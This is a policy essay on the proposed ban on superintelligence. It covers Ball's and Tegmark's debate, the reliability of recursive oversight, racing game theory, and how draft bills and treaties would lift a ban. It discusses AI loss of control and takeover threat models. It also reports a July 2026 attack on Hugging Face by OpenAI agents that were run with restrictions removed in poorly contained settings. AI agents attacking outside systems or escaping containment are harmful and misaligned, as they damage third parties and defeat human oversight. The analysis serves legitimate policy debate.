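Competition makes the comparison even less favourable. A physics laboratory that waited another year for a safety review risked some embarrassment and expense, and perhaps losing a discovery to a rival, whereas an AI company that waited could lose its market, and a government might fear losing a war. Physicists also had to agree about only one machine, which CERN would run in public view, while a consensus on superintelligence would have to cover every developer in the world.

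## Critics' objections and the signatories' answers

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who was the main staff writer of the Trump White House's AI Action Plan, has criticised FLI's statement at greater length than almost anyone. When FLI published it, Ball and Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, attacked it on X, and several of its supporters answered them there. The fullest account of that exchange is by Mowshowitz, who signed the statement and argues with Ball throughout. Ball makes his own case in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a podcast episode released on 21 November, and the host, Liron Shapira, has published a transcript.

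The two debaters, Ball and Tegmark, disagree about how dangerous AI is. Ball put the chance of AI taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies can keep releasing systems without approval. Shapira thinks their policies follow from these estimates, and that they would propose similar rules if they both put the risk between 25% and 40%. That is partly right, but Ball also fears what governments would do with the powers a ban gave them, and he could hold that fear at almost any estimate of the risk from AI.

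### A demand without a policy

Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign". Krishnan agreed and described it as a "Stop AI" letter. Hardin's press release contradicts that description by calling for controllable AI tools in health, energy and education rather than a general slowdown. But whether a law would stop useful AI depends on how legislators define the systems it bans.

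In Shapira's debate, Ball argued that a ban would need a statute defining superintelligence, and he expects the definition to be a bad one. He imagined a system that has largely solved mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than anyone alive, and speeds up many sciences, including AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark, but said many plausible definitions would forbid it. OpenAI's latest flagship was GPT-5 when he spoke, and he feared that a law would in practice allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 for looking too scary.

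Ball's system might be legal under the stricter of FLI's two definitions. But a system that speeds up AI research might soon help build a successor that the definition covers, so a cautious legislator would set a lower threshold and ban Ball's system too.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent as a way to create common knowledge before anyone works out a plan. Tegmark argued that people can rightly want a ban before anyone has defined its terms, using child labour as an example, as he does with child pornography. Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz accepts this but isn't convinced it is relevant.

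The lack of definitions matters once the campaign succeeds. The child labour example shows that a movement can start without definitions, but not that workable ones will follow. A factory inspector can check a child's age against a birth certificate, and legislators who set the working age too low can raise it the next year. Inspectors have no comparable document for a half-trained AI system, and if the legal threshold is too high, legislators may not get the chance to correct it.

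In the debate, Tegmark changed his approach and said that the law needn't define superintelligence at all. Legislators would list outcomes they won't accept, such as an AI system overthrowing the government or teaching terrorists to make biological weapons. Each company would then have to show that its system was safe enough in those respects, as with new medicines. He cited thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness, which he said had caused more than a hundred thousand American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact, the usual estimate is around ten thousand children harmed worldwide, few of them American, because the FDA refused to approve the drug. The true history supports Tegmark's argument better, because the FDA's insistence on more evidence spared the United States most of the harm.

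Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system rather than a ban, and said in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. The criticism was fair, because drug approval requires neither broad scientific agreement nor public support.

Ball also doubted that such rules would transfer to AI. American aviation regulators check a plane's parts against technical standards, down to the chemistry of the turbines, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody has comparable standards for a system that can do almost anything. Ball expected politicians to add demands of their own, such as a guarantee that a model won't cost jobs, and established businesses could then use the regulator to keep out competitors. He imagined a beneficial GPT-7 that displaces some workers. He thought nine judges would clear it unanimously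 if they voted only on whether it would take over the world, but a panel of union representatives and other interest groups might block it.

Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government. This is a good answer for the consensus condition, since safety reviewers can keep to a narrow question, but it doesn't help with the public condition. Voters may reject superintelligence because of jobs or religion, and Tegmark said many of the first signatories had such reasons. Ball would presumably regard such a vote as the failure he predicted, but if the public condition is understood as a requirement for legitimacy, the vote would be a proper use of the public's veto.

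### Whether a ban would stop the research needed to end it

Ball wrote on X that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the condition, which he paraphrased as "until proven safe", because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Kokotajlo was surprised because he imagined the drafters had added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too.

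Even so, Ball's position is coherent. Unlike a permanent ban, a conditional ban requires evidence of safety before it can be lifted. Ball argues that researchers can't get this evidence by speculation and would have to build superintelligence, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a restricted setting. The ban would therefore either prevent researchers from gathering the evidence or allow someone to build superintelligence while it is in force.

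One of the statement's defenders on X, whom Mowshowitz calls only Simeon, answered that developers can prove safety before they build. In Shapira's debate, Tegmark gave the example of nuclear reactors, which a company may not start building until it has calculated that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. But nuclear engineers know the physics, and they have decades of operating records for pumps, valves and earlier reactors. The nearest equivalent for superintelligence would be records of weaker AI systems, so whether the dilemma can be resolved depends on how much developers can learn from those records about superintelligence.

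A popular proposal for controlling superintelligence is recursive oversight, in which people supervise an AI system slightly more capable than they are, that system supervises a stronger one, and so on. Researchers can test the idea today by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. Tegmark said that he and three graduate students at MIT had estimated that this kind of control would fail 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario.

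A simple model shows why a chain is so demanding. If it has *n* links and each holds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the whole chain holds with probability

*qⁿ*.

If each of the ten links in a chain of supervision holds 90% of the time, the whole chain holds only 35% of the time. Tegmark's figure of 8% success would correspond to ten links that each hold about 78% of the time. For the chain to hold 99.9% of the time, each link would have to hold 99.99% of the time. Researchers could measure the reliability of the lowest links directly, but they would have to extrapolate to the highest ones, where the supervisor and the system it supervises would both be more capable than any person.

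Tests on weaker AI systems are much better at ruling out a method for controlling superintelligence than at showing that it will work. If a method can't control a system that is worse than people at most things, few scientists would trust it with one that is better at everything. If it does control the weaker system, the stronger one might still find a way around it. To reach a consensus, scientists would need some reason to think that the method's reliability doesn't depend on the system being weak, such as a theory that correctly predicted, before each test, how often the method would fail as models improved.

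Gathering better evidence is also risky. Researchers can learn more from test systems that are closer to superintelligence, but those systems are more dangerous if they escape. A certifying body could keep research safe by allowing only very weak systems, but researchers might then learn nothing useful. If it allowed research right up to the threshold, they might cross it by accident.

Ball adds that if some research has to go on, only a specially approved group could do it, and that group would have a monopoly. But requiring approval doesn't create a monopoly if several groups can get it. Tegmark compared self-improving AI with "gain-of-function" experiments, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. These experiments require special facilities and prior approval, but more than one laboratory can qualify. Several licensed AI laboratories could likewise test one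 another's methods under the same rules. However, Tegmark also mentioned the unproven suspicion that such experiments caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if they didn't, each additional licensed laboratory is another place where containment could fail.

The research dilemma doesn't rule out a conditional ban, because scientists can learn a good deal below the superintelligence threshold, and most of what they learn would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But that evidence may never be enough to produce a consensus. FLI's statement makes no exception for research above the threshold, so legislators would have to decide whether to add one.

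Ball also seems to object partly to the word "ban". He told Tegmark that, depending on the details, he might have supported a statement calling for investigation, or for guarantees that AI companies could give about tests of their models.

### Enforcement and concentrated power

Ball also fears that governments would end up building superintelligence themselves. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his argument on X that a ban with an exception for safety research would require a "sanctioned venue and institution", which a group of governments would control. Those governments already have armies and police, and they would also control the most powerful technology ever built. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

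In the debate, he said he fears a society in which a few people control the state through some tool of violence, a protected middle class lives off its legal privileges, and a large underclass has little power over its own life. He thinks many forms of regulation, including licensing, would make this much more likely. When asked, he named tyranny, rather than losing the AI race to China, as his worst case.

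Mowshowitz read Ball and Krishnan as offering only two choices, building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible or handing the world to an organisation with almost unchecked power, and he rejected both. Alexander questioned whether an international ban would take the form Ball expects, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Simeon replied that countries ban unsafe technologies all the time without centralising power. He thought a much better arrangement than the one Ball imagined was possible, with more safety and less centralisation.

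Simeon's reply works well within a country but less well between countries. A government can forbid a dangerous drug, inspect factories and prosecute sellers without owning a drug company. If a neighbouring country allows the drug, most of the harm falls on people there, whereas one country's superintelligence could endanger everyone. Tegmark's comparison with hydrogen bombs is a closer match. He is not allowed to do new plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, and treaties restrict the spread of nuclear weapons without a world government. But several countries have built nuclear weapons since those treaties began, and even one such failure might defeat a ban on superintelligence.

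Ball's argument also combines two kinds of power, power over companies and ownership of a superintelligence. Inspectors who can enter data centres have only the first. The concentration of power he fears most comes from the research exception, which lets someone build the system. A ban without the exception would avoid this danger, but it would also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that might end the ban.

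Inspections could also become more intrusive the longer the ban lasted. According to an article in *Persuasion*, governments could monitor and enforce an agreement because advanced AI depends on a large and traceable industrial process. A reader commented on the site that superintelligence would need a better learning algorithm rather than more hardware, and that today's data centres are already big enough. This is one person's unsupported opinion, but the general point is sound. Suppose that building superintelligence takes 100,000 specialised chips, and that better algorithms and hardware halve the number every year. After ten years it would take about 98. Inspectors can watch a few dozen giant data centres, but policing every group of a hundred chips would require the kind of surveillance that worries Ball.

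Other critics think a ban would restrain only the countries that obey it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the proposal futile and predicts it would hand the technology to China, rogue states and criminals. Ball also thinks it would be very damaging for the United States to slow down while others don't, though his argument doesn't depend on this.

Tegmark answers that there are two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with controllable tools. The other is to release the first superintelligence, which he calls a suicide race because nobody knows how to control the result. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to forbid anything that might overthrow it. As evidence, he cited Elon Musk's account of giving senior officials this warning in 2023 and seeing them look unhappy. Tegmark added that China introduced its first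 AI regulations within a month. But Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since 2022, so the timing is weak evidence that the warning led to regulation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues develop the idea more formally in their 2026 paper on whether the world is doomed to an AI race, using game theory to argue that national self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium. A simplified game with invented numbers illustrates the logic. Two countries each choose whether to race. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. If either country races, there is a 20% chance that people lose control of the system, in which case both countries lose 9. If both race and people keep control, each country has an even chance of winning. The table shows the average result for one of the countries.

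| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2.6 |
| Race | −1.0 | −1.8 |

A country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 0, against −1.0 for racing) and to race if its rival races (−1.8, against −2.6 for holding back). Each country would therefore keep to a moratorium out of self-interest as long as it was confident that the other would too. They would need a reliable way to check on each other, but they wouldn't need a world body to enforce the moratorium.

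The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With these payoffs, a country whose rival holds back should do the same only if it puts the risk of losing control above 10%. A leader who shared Ball's estimate of 0.01% would race whatever the rival did. Roussel and colleagues therefore care whether people around the world increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. The game also has only two players, who agree about the risk and can control their own companies. With ten countries, the most optimistic one could start the race.

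Countries might also deter each other by threatening to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. This would not require a central authority, but a false alarm could start a war.

Some signatories also fear concentrated power, but in the hands of AI companies. *The perpetual technological cage*, written by a signatory, argues that unless superintelligence is developed under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. According to Tegmark, Senator Bernie Sanders worries about a vast concentration of power in a small group in San Francisco.

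Ball is right that a single international project to build superintelligence would be dangerous, and FLI's wording doesn't prevent one. But a company that built superintelligence first could acquire much the same power with less legal oversight, so the danger of concentrated power is not a reason to oppose a ban.

### Whether the ban could ever end

A commenter under Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met FLI's conditions. The commenter suspected that the conditions were an excuse to suppress publicly visible AI more or less forever, or until secret military work or Chinese progress made it obvious that somebody had ignored the ban. The whaling moratorium shows that a supposedly reviewable ban can indeed outlast the scientific problem that helped to justify it.

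Tegmark replies that learning from accidents was a sensible way to regulate fire and cars, but doesn't work for technologies so powerful that even one mistake is too many. He thinks hydrogen bombs are already that powerful. On this view, earlier technologies didn't meet FLI's conditions because they didn't need to.

Ball prefers the traditional approach, in which companies release products, courts award damages when someone is hurt, and official standards follow once people have enough experience to write good ones. He expected standards for general AI models to take a decade or more to develop. But he conceded in Shapira's debate that lawsuits work badly for the rarest and worst outcomes. If someone used OpenAI's model to start a pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover only a small fraction of their losses. He agreed that such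 risks are a classic case for policy beyond liability. That concession weakens the historical objection considerably, since superintelligence would be the extreme case of such a risk.

A deeper version of the objection is that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued this for years. One of his arguments is a paradox in which someone orders an always-obedient AI system to disobey. It disobeys whether it follows the order or refuses it, so complete control by direct orders is impossible.

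An order to disobey creates a paradox, so no system can follow every conceivable order, but neither can a soldier or a simple computer program. People who ask for controllable AI mostly want to be able to correct it and switch it off, and the paradox doesn't prevent either. Yampolskiy's other arguments, including the difficulty of predicting what a more intelligent system will do, are harder to dismiss.

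Mowshowitz's answer is that the aim should be acceptable risk, not proof or perfect control, since never building superintelligence would have large costs too.

This answer needs both a numerical limit on risk and a period of time. If regulators borrowed the limit in Tegmark's reactor example and allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year, the expected deaths in the first year would be 800,000. If the annual risk stayed the same, the chance of extinction would be about 1% over a century, 10% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand. A limit that suits a reactor, whose worst accident leaves most of the world unharmed, is far too high for superintelligence. For the total risk to stay small indefinitely, the annual risk would have to keep falling.

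Yampolskiy and Mowshowitz could both be right. Perfect, permanent control might be impossible, but the risk over the next century could still be low enough for most people to accept. Nobody knows whether the risk can be made that low, and the possibility that it can't should worry the signatories who hope the ban will be lifted.

The possibility that the conditions can never be met is not a reason to oppose the ban. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, the ban should be permanent, and conditions that superintelligence could still meet would be defective. The objection holds only as a complaint about candour, because supporters who think the conditions are impossible to meet should call the ban permanent. Tegmark seems to want a delay, since he spoke of being better off with a safe superintelligence in 20 years than with a rushed one in three.

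### When the ban would start to affect AI companies

Mowshowitz reassured critics that a reasonable ban would have little effect for the next few years, relying on their own expectation that superintelligence was further off. He read the ban as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence to exist.

That expectation fits Krishnan, who has said he doesn't expect even human-level AI any time soon, better than it fits Ball. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ball gave an 80–90% chance of something he would regard as superintelligence within 20 years. If the chance were the same every year, that would mean a 21–29% chance within the first three years. Many people would call that substantial, although Ball may well expect most of the chance to come later, and his idea of superintelligence may be looser than FLI's.

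The gap between AGI and superintelligence could also be short. In 2025, Tegmark, Bengio and others published a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult and scored models against it. According to Marketing AI Institute, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. OpenAI released them 29 months apart, so a straight line through the two scores would reach 100% in early 2029. Two scores are too few for a reliable forecast, and the last abilities might be the hardest to achieve. One signatory who commented on Mowshowitz's post thinks any AGI could become superintelligent just by running on more hardware or in many copies. If so, a ban that starts at superintelligence would come too late, and it should cover AGI as well. Another commenter agreed with that aim but doubted there was enough consensus for it yet.

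Automated AI research could bring the date forward again. In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building a true automated AI researcher in a little over two years. Ball wrote two posts on recursive self-improvement in February 2026, the second about what policymakers should do. In the debate, he had argued that every general-purpose technology improves itself to some extent, as when people use iron tools to make better iron, and that none has run out of control. Tegmark replied that people had always been part of the process and had set its pace. If AI systems do the research themselves, people will no longer set the pace, and Mowshowitz's version of the ban might apply to the first laboratory that removes them from the process.

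The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is mixed evidence. People can find it alarming without thinking that OpenAI's agents were close to superintelligence. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, regards superintelligence as a fantasy but calls OpenAI's experiments reckless. He says the company took a common type of AI agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many of the agents in poorly contained environments. He believes it did so to make quick progress on a hacking test that it considered a milestone towards superintelligence.

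A ban limited to actions that might directly create superintelligence would probably not have covered that test. In this respect Mowshowitz was right that a reasonable ban would leave current work alone, but such a ban would not have prevented the attack. A ban broad enough to prevent it would have stopped experiments at a leading company within a year of the statement.

The Hugging Face attack also exposes a weakness in Ball's argument. He told Tegmark that he didn't think OpenAI or its main competitors would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide hadn't known what their drug would do either. The harm in the attack came from a test, so good judgement about what to release would not have prevented it.

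Mowshowitz's reassurance was reasonable in October 2025 for critics who expected superintelligence to be decades away. By autumn 2026, AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, and most researchers in the Cybernews poll took the risk from self-improving AI seriously. Supporters could no longer assume that the ban would not hold AI companies back in the near future, and they would do better to argue that the benefits of delay outweighed the losses.

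## How bills and treaty drafts decide when a ban ends

Critics doubt that a ban on superintelligence could ever end. Legally, that depends on who has the power to end it, and FLI's statement doesn't give anyone that power. People who draft a treaty or statute have to give it to someone. So far they have given it to two governments, to a legislature, and to a department that doesn't exist yet.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a model treaty with a commentary on each article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R.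 10538 in the House), which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

| Draft | What it bans | Who can end the ban | Scientific test | Public test | How the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model treaty | Superintelligence, large training runs, some AI research | The United States and China | Suggested outside the treaty text | None | Both governments agree to an amendment |
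| Data-centre moratorium | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Congress | None for ending it, but new laws must require safety reviews of AI products | New laws must let communities reject data centres | Congress passes the listed laws and expressly ends the moratorium |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | A later Congress | None | Elections to Congress | Repeal |
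| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Development of other advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Advice from experts | None | The department has rules and a review process in place |
| ControlAI's draft UK bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research | A later Parliament | None | Elections to Parliament | Repeal |

The treaty's introduction and the data-centre bill both include FLI's two conditions, but neither makes them a legal requirement for ending a ban.

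### Two governments with a veto each

Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as an example of what FLI's prohibition "could look like in practice". Article I bars each party from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. The preamble's reference to "present conditions" suggests a temporary ban, but Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration.

An Executive Council can amend the treaty. Its initial members are the United States and China, and both must agree to any amendment. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to adopt what they propose. Unless the council admitted more members, two governments representing about a fifth of the world's people could end the ban for everyone without having to ask their own publics first.

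Either government can also keep the ban in place by refusing to amend it. This is a serious obstacle to lifting the ban early, since each government would have to trust the other's safety work. But the obstacle would disappear if both governments decided at the same time that they wanted superintelligence, whatever scientists thought.

Scher and colleagues describe the scientific test in the introductory part of their paper. They suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions might include a strong field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. They also suggest a development project under global monitoring that "proceeds with due caution".

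This comes closer to FLI's wording than most of the paraphrases. A consensus that the methods work would show that superintelligence *can* be safe, and a monitored, cautious project would be a reason to think that it *will* be. World leaders might also want progress on unemployment and concentrated power first. The paper doesn't list public support, though its first page quotes FLI's public condition.

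Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate. An appendix describes six stages through which governments might reach and use the agreement. In the fifth, the world works on the obstacles to safe superintelligence, and in the sixth it builds superintelligence using the solutions. The appendix gives no test for moving from the fifth stage to the sixth, the decision to which FLI's two conditions apply.

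The treaty is much stricter about countries that want to leave. A government must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence. A country that left would therefore still face the ban, unlike Japan, which was able to resume whaling after leaving the whaling commission. These measures might not work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

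### Limits that rise in steps

A ban can end in stages. The treaty's working limits are on computing power, because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before training it. The treaty forbids training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Some existing models exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so countries could keep using it but couldn't train another one like it.

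A technical body under the treaty can change these limits unless the United States or China vetoes the change. It can also test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits need revising. The parties could therefore relax the restrictions gradually without changing the ban in Article I. This would be easier than an amendment, which both governments must approve, because a higher limit could take effect if neither objected.

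*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by FLI's Anthony Aguirre, also relies on computing limits. Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit, and forbid anything larger until countries agreed to raise the cap. He would also limit how fast a system may run.

A computing limit can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. If that continued, a run at the 10²⁴ limit after *t* years would be worth

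10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

of today's FLOP. After five years that is about 2.4 × 10²⁶, so developers could train far more capable systems under an unchanged limit. To hold ability constant, the technical body would have to divide the limit by three every year, and after a little over four years it would fall below 10²², where monitoring now starts. The treaty therefore also forbids research into better training algorithms. Without that restriction, the ban would be getting weaker every year while governments were still discussing whether to lift it.

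AI companies have promised a looser version of the stepwise approach. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development" if its technology went beyond what it could operate safely, until it had safeguards in place. Meta and Anthropic made similar commitments. Under this approach, a company may build more capable systems as its safeguards improve, but the company itself judges whether those safeguards are good enough. Sanders's office complains that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to fulfill its commitment.

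Stepwise limits would fit the consensus condition fairly well if an independent body made that judgement, because scientists would only have to agree about the next step and would have evidence from the last one. But the maximum acceptable risk would have to apply to the whole series of steps, since thirty steps that each carried a 1% chance of catastrophe would together carry a chance of about 26%.

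The public condition is harder to meet by adjusting computing limits. Few voters would notice a technical change like a new limit, so developers might reach superintelligence through a series of such changes without anyone having asked the public about it. A law could prevent this by setting in advance a level above which any further increase needs a public vote.

### Congress as the judge of its own conditions

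Sanders quoted FLI's sentence in the findings of his data-centre bill, the part that explains why Congress should act. The moratorium itself has a different set of conditions. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had enacted laws to ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
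- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing people from their jobs.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can approve or reject them.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

The moratorium ends when the new laws meet the listed requirements and a law expressly ends the moratorium. Unlike FLI's sentence, this rule makes the conditions sufficient as well as necessary. It also seems to prevent Congress from lifting the moratorium until it has protected the public.

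M has little legal force. One US Congress can't bind a later one, so a later Congress could end the moratorium with a one-line law, without meeting any of the other conditions, and courts would almost certainly follow the new law. T is the only condition that Congress couldn't avoid. The list would still have some political value, because opponents of a one-line repeal could point to each promise that Congress had broken.

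The list would also be hard to satisfy honestly. It requires laws that *ensure* no new data centre will increase consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and economists could argue for years about whether a particular law does that. It also requires preventing job losses from AI, which is harder still. FLI's critics say its conditions are impossible to meet, and that criticism applies at least as well to this list.

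The first item is the closest to a scientific test. It resembles the drug approval that Tegmark cites, but it covers only a product's release, not its development. Existing data centres could keep running, so a company could keep developing more powerful systems on the chips it already had. The community's right to reject a data centre is the closest to a public test, but people would be deciding about a building near their homes, not about superintelligence.

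Alongside the moratorium, the bill bars exports of chips and other hardware for large-scale AI to countries without laws comparable to those on the list. That restriction has no end date, so it would remain after American companies had started building again.

### A pause that ends when a department is ready

The September bill is closer to FLI's proposal because it bans superintelligence itself. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' press release, in which Sanders says the bill would "permanently ban" development. A permanent ban is consistent with FLI's sentence, but signatories such as Bengio, who hope to advance toward superintelligence safely, would have to persuade a later Congress to repeal it.

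Some of the bill's supporters also seem to have a temporary ban in mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, as saying a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

The pause on other advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was "up and running" and had set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The department would also enforce the permanent ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite it.

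Scientists would have a limited role. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, describes an advisory board of AI experts who would give the department "independent scientific and technical advice". The department could ignore that advice, and nothing in the summary requires the board to agree that the rules are good enough before the pause ends.

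The pause therefore ends once rules exist, whether or not they work. A president who wanted to end it could appoint a secretary to publish weak rules within weeks, while one who wanted to prolong it could leave the department unfinished. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, so weak rules are the more realistic danger under the current government. A better trigger would be an independent finding that the review process catches dangerous models, perhaps from a trial in which evaluators submitted models with hidden flaws.

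Sanders said in his 3 September announcement that the American people "and people throughout the world must determine that future". His and Casar's summaries of the bill don't mention a referendum, a citizens' assembly or any other way of asking them. The international part of the bill commits the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence and using tools such as export controls.

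### The British draft and its missing end

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the British proposal as a first step toward an international agreement. The group wrote the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Under the draft as it stood in May 2026, anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked on superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could face a penalty of 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater.

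Several of the lesser powers in the draft have time limits. For example, the Home Secretary may order a developer to stop an activity in an emergency, but the order lasts at most six months, and renewing it requires a statement of reasons to Parliament. The Home Secretary must also set out the evidence for the precautions required of ordinary AI developers, and review that evidence at least every six months.

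The ban has no review, expiry date or conditions for lifting. The Home Secretary can add to the list of forbidden shortcuts to superintelligence but can't remove automated AI research from it. A developer can't plead good intentions, a voluntary safety code or the needs of other research as a defence. The government must seek a treaty that prohibits superintelligence worldwide, and the draft has no provision for ending that prohibition either.

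The six-monthly review would be a useful model for a lifting clause. It already requires a minister to publish a threat model, explain how each precaution reduces the risk and consider the best scientific evidence. As drafted, it covers the evidence for every minor precaution but not for the ban. A similar report on the ban could set out what researchers still need to show before Parliament considers lifting it.

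### Definitions that cover today's AI

The definition of superintelligence determines when a ban starts to affect anyone, and Dean Ball predicted that legislators would write a bad definition. Sanders and Casar changed theirs within three weeks. Their first summary covered any system that matched or exceeded human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have included AGI and perhaps some existing systems. The version they introduced on 23 September requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". This is still broader than FLI's "essentially all cognitive tasks", and neither summary specifies whether "human" means an average person or the best expert.

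Both versions have an alternative test of whether a system could disempower humanity. In the draft treaty and the British bill, danger is the only test. The treaty, by Scher and colleagues, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. ControlAI's bill defines it as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or evade the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

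A ban that defines superintelligence by its danger may contain its own lifting condition. Suppose that researchers build a system more intelligent than anyone alive and find a way to prevent it from overcoming the authorities. If a court took the safeguards into account, the system wouldn't count as superintelligence and the ban wouldn't apply. A judge and jury would then decide the question that FLI reserves for scientists, and the prosecution would have to prove that the system was dangerous. If the court considered only what the system could do without its safeguards, even a perfectly controlled superintelligence would be illegal forever. ControlAI's draft refers to a system's "capabilities", which favours the second reading, but legislators should settle the point explicitly.

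The most detailed criticism of the American bill concerns systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November 2026, points out that the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, the first of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody may develop, own, fund or deploy a system with any of them, including for use inside a company.

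Schlangen then quotes the sponsors' press release, which claims that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits. If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already use. He also objects that criminal penalties, which reach 20 years in prison, apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

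When an interviewer asked Casar how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to this same bill, which doesn't answer the complaint about the missing definition. The sponsors partly answer the wider charge in their press release, where Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities such as AI developing new AI instead of humans. He evidently wants to stop some of what companies do now, so the sponsors intended the consequence that Schlangen found. Still, "greatly accelerate" is too vague for a criminal law. The maker of a programming assistant that doubled a researcher's output would have to guess whether the law applied to it.

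ControlAI's draft provides the kind of definition that Schlangen says is missing. It lists the tasks that make up AI research, such as choosing hypotheses, designing experiments and training models. An AI system breaks the rule if it does a substantial part of this work and determines or influences the aims or methods, unless a person specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could check its practice against this test and comply by requiring human approval before each of those stages.

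The British draft is also harsher because it presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence if a company's work materially improves certain skills, including hacking. Many new general-purpose models are better at hacking than the models they replace. The company could still defend itself by showing that it had taken proper care, but it would start at a disadvantage.

These broad definitions make the lack of clauses for lifting a ban more important. If a permanent ban covered only a distant technology, legislators could set the conditions for lifting it later, but a permanent ban on abilities that existing models already have would affect companies from its first day. The American bill does give those companies one route to approval. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and companies could apply for approval of models without them.

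### What repeal provides and what it lacks

If a law has no clause for lifting the ban, the legislature has to repeal it. Repeal is a form of public assent, because elected representatives vote in the open after a debate, and voters can remove them afterwards. Repeal is harder in some countries than in others. In the United States, it needs majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. In Britain, a majority in the House of Commons is usually enough, because the Lords can delay most bills but not block them.

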